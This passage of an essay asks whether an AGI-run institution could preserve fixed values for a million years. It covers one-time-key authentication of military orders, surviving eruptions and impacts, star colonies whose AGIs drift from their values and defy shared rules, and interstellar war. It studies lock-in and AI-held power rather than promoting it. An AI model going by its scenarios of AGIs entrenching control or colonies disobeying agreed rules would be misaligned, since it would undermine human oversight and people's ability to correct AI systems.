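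Suppose *p* is 101, and the court and a military base have secretly agreed that *a* is 17 and *b* is 40. To send order number 5, the court computes 17 × 5 + 40 = 125, divides by 101 and sends the remainder, 24, as a tag with the order. The base does the same calculation and checks that the tags match. Someone who intercepts the order cannot work out *a* and *b*, because for each of the 101 possible values of *a*, there is a value of *b* that also gives 24. Each of these pairs gives a different tag for order number 6. A forger therefore has a 1 in 101 chance of guessing the right tag, however powerful their computer is. With a 128-bit prime, the chance is about one in 10³⁸.

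The court needs a new key for every order, because an eavesdropper could solve for both numbers if the court used the same key twice. At 32 bytes per key, a base that received 1,000 orders a day would need about 12 terabytes of keys for a million years, which would fit on six of Microsoft's glass plates.

Battarbee and colleagues compare this method with others that rely on different assumptions.

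| Method | What its security relies on | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Standard digital signatures | A particular mathematical problem is hard | A discovery could break every device that uses it |
| Lamport signatures | Some calculation is easy to do but hard to reverse | In the basic version, keys are huge and sign only once |
| Message authentication codes | The same general assumption | Only those who share the secret key can check a message |
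| Universal hashing | Keys are random, secret and used once | Both sides need all their keys in advance |

Universal hashing works poorly in a large network because every pair of members needs its own keys. A thousand bases that all had to contact one another would need almost 500,000 sets of keys. A centralised institution would need only a thousand, one for each base's link to the court, but a thief who copied the court's keys could forge orders to every base.

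The founders would therefore replace a mathematical risk with the physical problem of guarding the keys. They could require both a universal-hash tag and an ordinary signature, so that neither a theft of keys nor a mathematical discovery would be enough to forge an order. None of this would help if someone deceived the judges into issuing a harmful order, since the tag would be genuine.

The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks AI has become good at breaking codes at an ideal time, while the world is choosing new ones. He makes an exception for the case where AI undermines all the hard problems that the new codes rely on. Founders could likewise benefit by having their best AGIs attack every code for decades before building one into an army.

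### Disasters that starve people but not machines

If nature were the only threat to the institution, and threatened it as much as it threatens humanity, the institution would have a 37% chance of lasting a million years. For a 99% chance, it would have to be about 100 times as hard to destroy as humanity, or about 500 times as hard if nature were one of five equal threats.

A machine-run institution could easily withstand biological diseases, since machines cannot catch them. Something like a computer virus might arise by accident, but *AGI and Lock-in* argues that frequent resets and error correction would leave it little chance to evolve.

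Large impacts and eruptions threaten people mainly by filling the air with dust, which can block sunlight for years. Plants die, and then the animals that eat them. An institution with nuclear power or enough stored energy could keep operating until the dust cleared.

A dominant institution would have to survive repeated huge volcanic eruptions. Toba, in Sumatra, had one about 74,000 years ago. If eruptions of that size come about every 75,000 years, the institution will face around 13 in a million years. To keep the total risk below 1%, each could have no more than about a 1 in 1,300 chance of destroying it. That seems achievable for a body that stores supplies and learns from each eruption, though it must also keep preparing after 50,000 years without one.

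Impacts as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs are much rarer, but if every one of them destroyed the institution, they alone would account for all of the 1% risk that a 99% chance of survival allows. If natural disasters may cause only a fifth of that risk, the institution would have to survive at least four in five such impacts, even if no other natural disaster posed any risk. It could do this by deflecting asteroids or keeping deep shelters with independent power. Much larger objects could melt the Earth's surface, but they are rarer still.

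Machines are also vulnerable to some things that people are not. A solar storm in 1859 disrupted telegraph lines but otherwise had little effect on people. A stronger one could damage power grids and satellites around the world, which would harm an institution made of computers more than a village of farmers. The institution could protect itself with shielded copies and spare equipment. It would also need enough spare chips to last until it had rebuilt its factories, because it could not use even a perfect copy of its constitution without a working computer.

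The ageing Sun is not a problem over millions of years. *AGI and Lock-in* cites predictions that plants and animals will die out in one to two billion years and that the Sun will consume the Earth in seven to eight billion. To last longer, an institution would have to move or find a way to alter the Sun or the Earth's orbit.

A hundredfold improvement on humanity's odds looks realistic for a well-prepared institution, because the disasters that pose the most risk to us would mostly kill by destroying our food, which machines don't need. The estimate is less secure for hazards that nobody has thought of, and machines may face more of those than we do.

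### Colonies that cannot ask for instructions

Moving to other stars would protect the institution from anything that destroyed a single planet. In a review for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Beckstead found that the best-informed people generally expect space colonisation to be possible eventually. He found no book or scientific paper arguing that it was impossible in principle.

Distance would make it much harder for a central authority to settle questions of interpretation. The nearest star is just over four light-years away, so an official there who asked Earth whether ten thousand copies of an AGI could vote would wait more than eight years for an answer. If the AGIs ran a thousand times faster than people, the wait would feel like more than 8,000 years. Each colony would therefore need its own judges, started from its own stored original. It could at least bring a supply of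 secret keys to check that messages from Earth were genuine.

An institution confined to a few neighbouring star systems could settle disputes by correspondence, but colonies across the galaxy could not, because the Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years wide. Finnveden and colleagues think such colonies could still stay faithful to a shared goal if each had stable values from the start. The colonies might develop different ways of carrying out that goal, but they could all keep identical rules for settling these differences if they ever met.

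For example, one colony might give every copy of a citizen a vote, while another gives all the copies one vote between them. A joint vote could not settle the dispute fairly, because the first colony could win by making more copies. Their shared rule could instead be to restart the stored original AGI, let it hear both sides and accept its decision. This would work well for honest disagreements, but a colony whose values had drifted might read the rule differently or refuse to follow it. The outcome would then depend on which colony was stronger.

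Adding colonies raises the chance that the goal survives somewhere but lowers the chance that it survives everywhere. If each of 1,000 colonies has an independent 99% chance of keeping the goal for a million years, at least one almost certainly will, but the chance that all of them will is only about 1 in 23,000. For a 99% chance that all of them keep it, each colony's chance of losing it must be no more than about 1 in 100,000. How much this matters depends on what a single colony that has lost the goal could do to the others.

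### Can one colony endanger the rest?

If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, a disloyal colony would be a loss but not a catastrophe. MacAskill thinks whoever first settled each system might then be able to hold it indefinitely. Beren Millidge reaches a similar view about wars between galaxies in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*.

One reason is that invaders have to stop when they arrive. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) explains that a fleet can use equipment at home to launch its ships, but cannot count on finding any at its destination to slow them down. It therefore has to carry fuel for braking, and accelerating that fuel at launch takes extra energy.

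The rocket equation shows how steeply the fuel needed to stop rises with speed. If a ship's engine expels exhaust at a tenth of the speed of light, stopping from half the speed of light takes 242 tonnes of fuel for every tonne that arrives. Stopping from 90% of the speed of light takes about 2.5 million tonnes. Peaceful settlers face the same problem, but they can send one tiny probe and build everything else after landing. Invaders who tried this would have to start building in a system full of defenders.

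However, a projectile does not need to stop, so it may be possible to destroy a system that nobody could conquer. Defence may also be weaker between neighbouring stars than between galaxies, because attackers travel a shorter distance.

Jordan Stone's *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) argues that a civilisation spread across the galaxy would almost certainly be destroyed eventually. One colony might release self-replicating machines programmed to kill, or trigger "vacuum decay", a hypothetical collapse of space into a more stable state that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Even a tiny risk adds up when many independent groups can cause the disaster. If each of a million star systems had a one in a billion chance of causing one each year, a disaster would be expected about once every thousand years.

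Stone guesses there is a 50% chance that vacuum decay is physically possible. He considers killer machines certainly possible and gives them a 75% chance of ending a galactic civilisation if somebody released them. A reader of *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* objected that most of the disasters on Stone's list either allow some defence or depend on shaky assumptions about physics.

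The argument about braking also applies to self-replicating machines, because they have to stop before they can build more of themselves. They would then meet the same defenders as any other invader. Vacuum decay would not have to stop, and nobody could see it coming. Stone's argument is therefore much stronger if physics allows such a weapon.

This argument is weaker for an AGI-based institution, because its colonies would not be independent. Their AGIs would all come from the same original and share its unwillingness to destroy the galaxy. Stone suggests that aligned superintelligences watching every part of the galaxy might prevent such disasters. But if one disloyal colony could destroy the galaxy, the institution would need every colony to stay loyal, and adding colonies would make it less safe.

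Founders who want their institution to last only a million years could avoid most of this by settling only a few nearby star systems. They would still have to stop everyone else from leaving, possibly for the whole million years.

### Competitors from elsewhere

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson objects that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation for a very long time would, in roughly a billion years, have to compete with "grabby" aliens, which keep expanding into new territory. He concludes that "forever just isn't at issue here".

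His estimate is a serious objection to the claim that an institution could last a trillion years, but it hardly affects the claim about a million. If the chance of meeting aliens were constant over time and the average wait were a billion years, the chance of meeting them within a million years would be about 0.1%. *AGI and Lock-in* also cites a 2022 analysis by Tristan Cook suggesting that we will probably not see another civilisation for billions of years, even on assumptions favourable to aliens.

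Over longer periods, meeting aliens becomes a real possibility. MacAskill thinks there is around a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe if all life on Earth died out. If that is right, an institution that occupied the same region for long enough would have a similar chance of finding them at its borders. The outcome would depend largely on whether defence still had the advantage. If it did not, an institution that had stopped all research to protect its values would be in a poor position, because the aliens might have continued their research for a billion years.

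Cosmic expansion would eventually remove this threat. Finnveden and colleagues cite a prediction that in about 150 billion years, space will have expanded so much that travellers can reach only a few dozen of the nearest galaxies. If one institution controlled all of those galaxies by then, no outsider could ever reach it.
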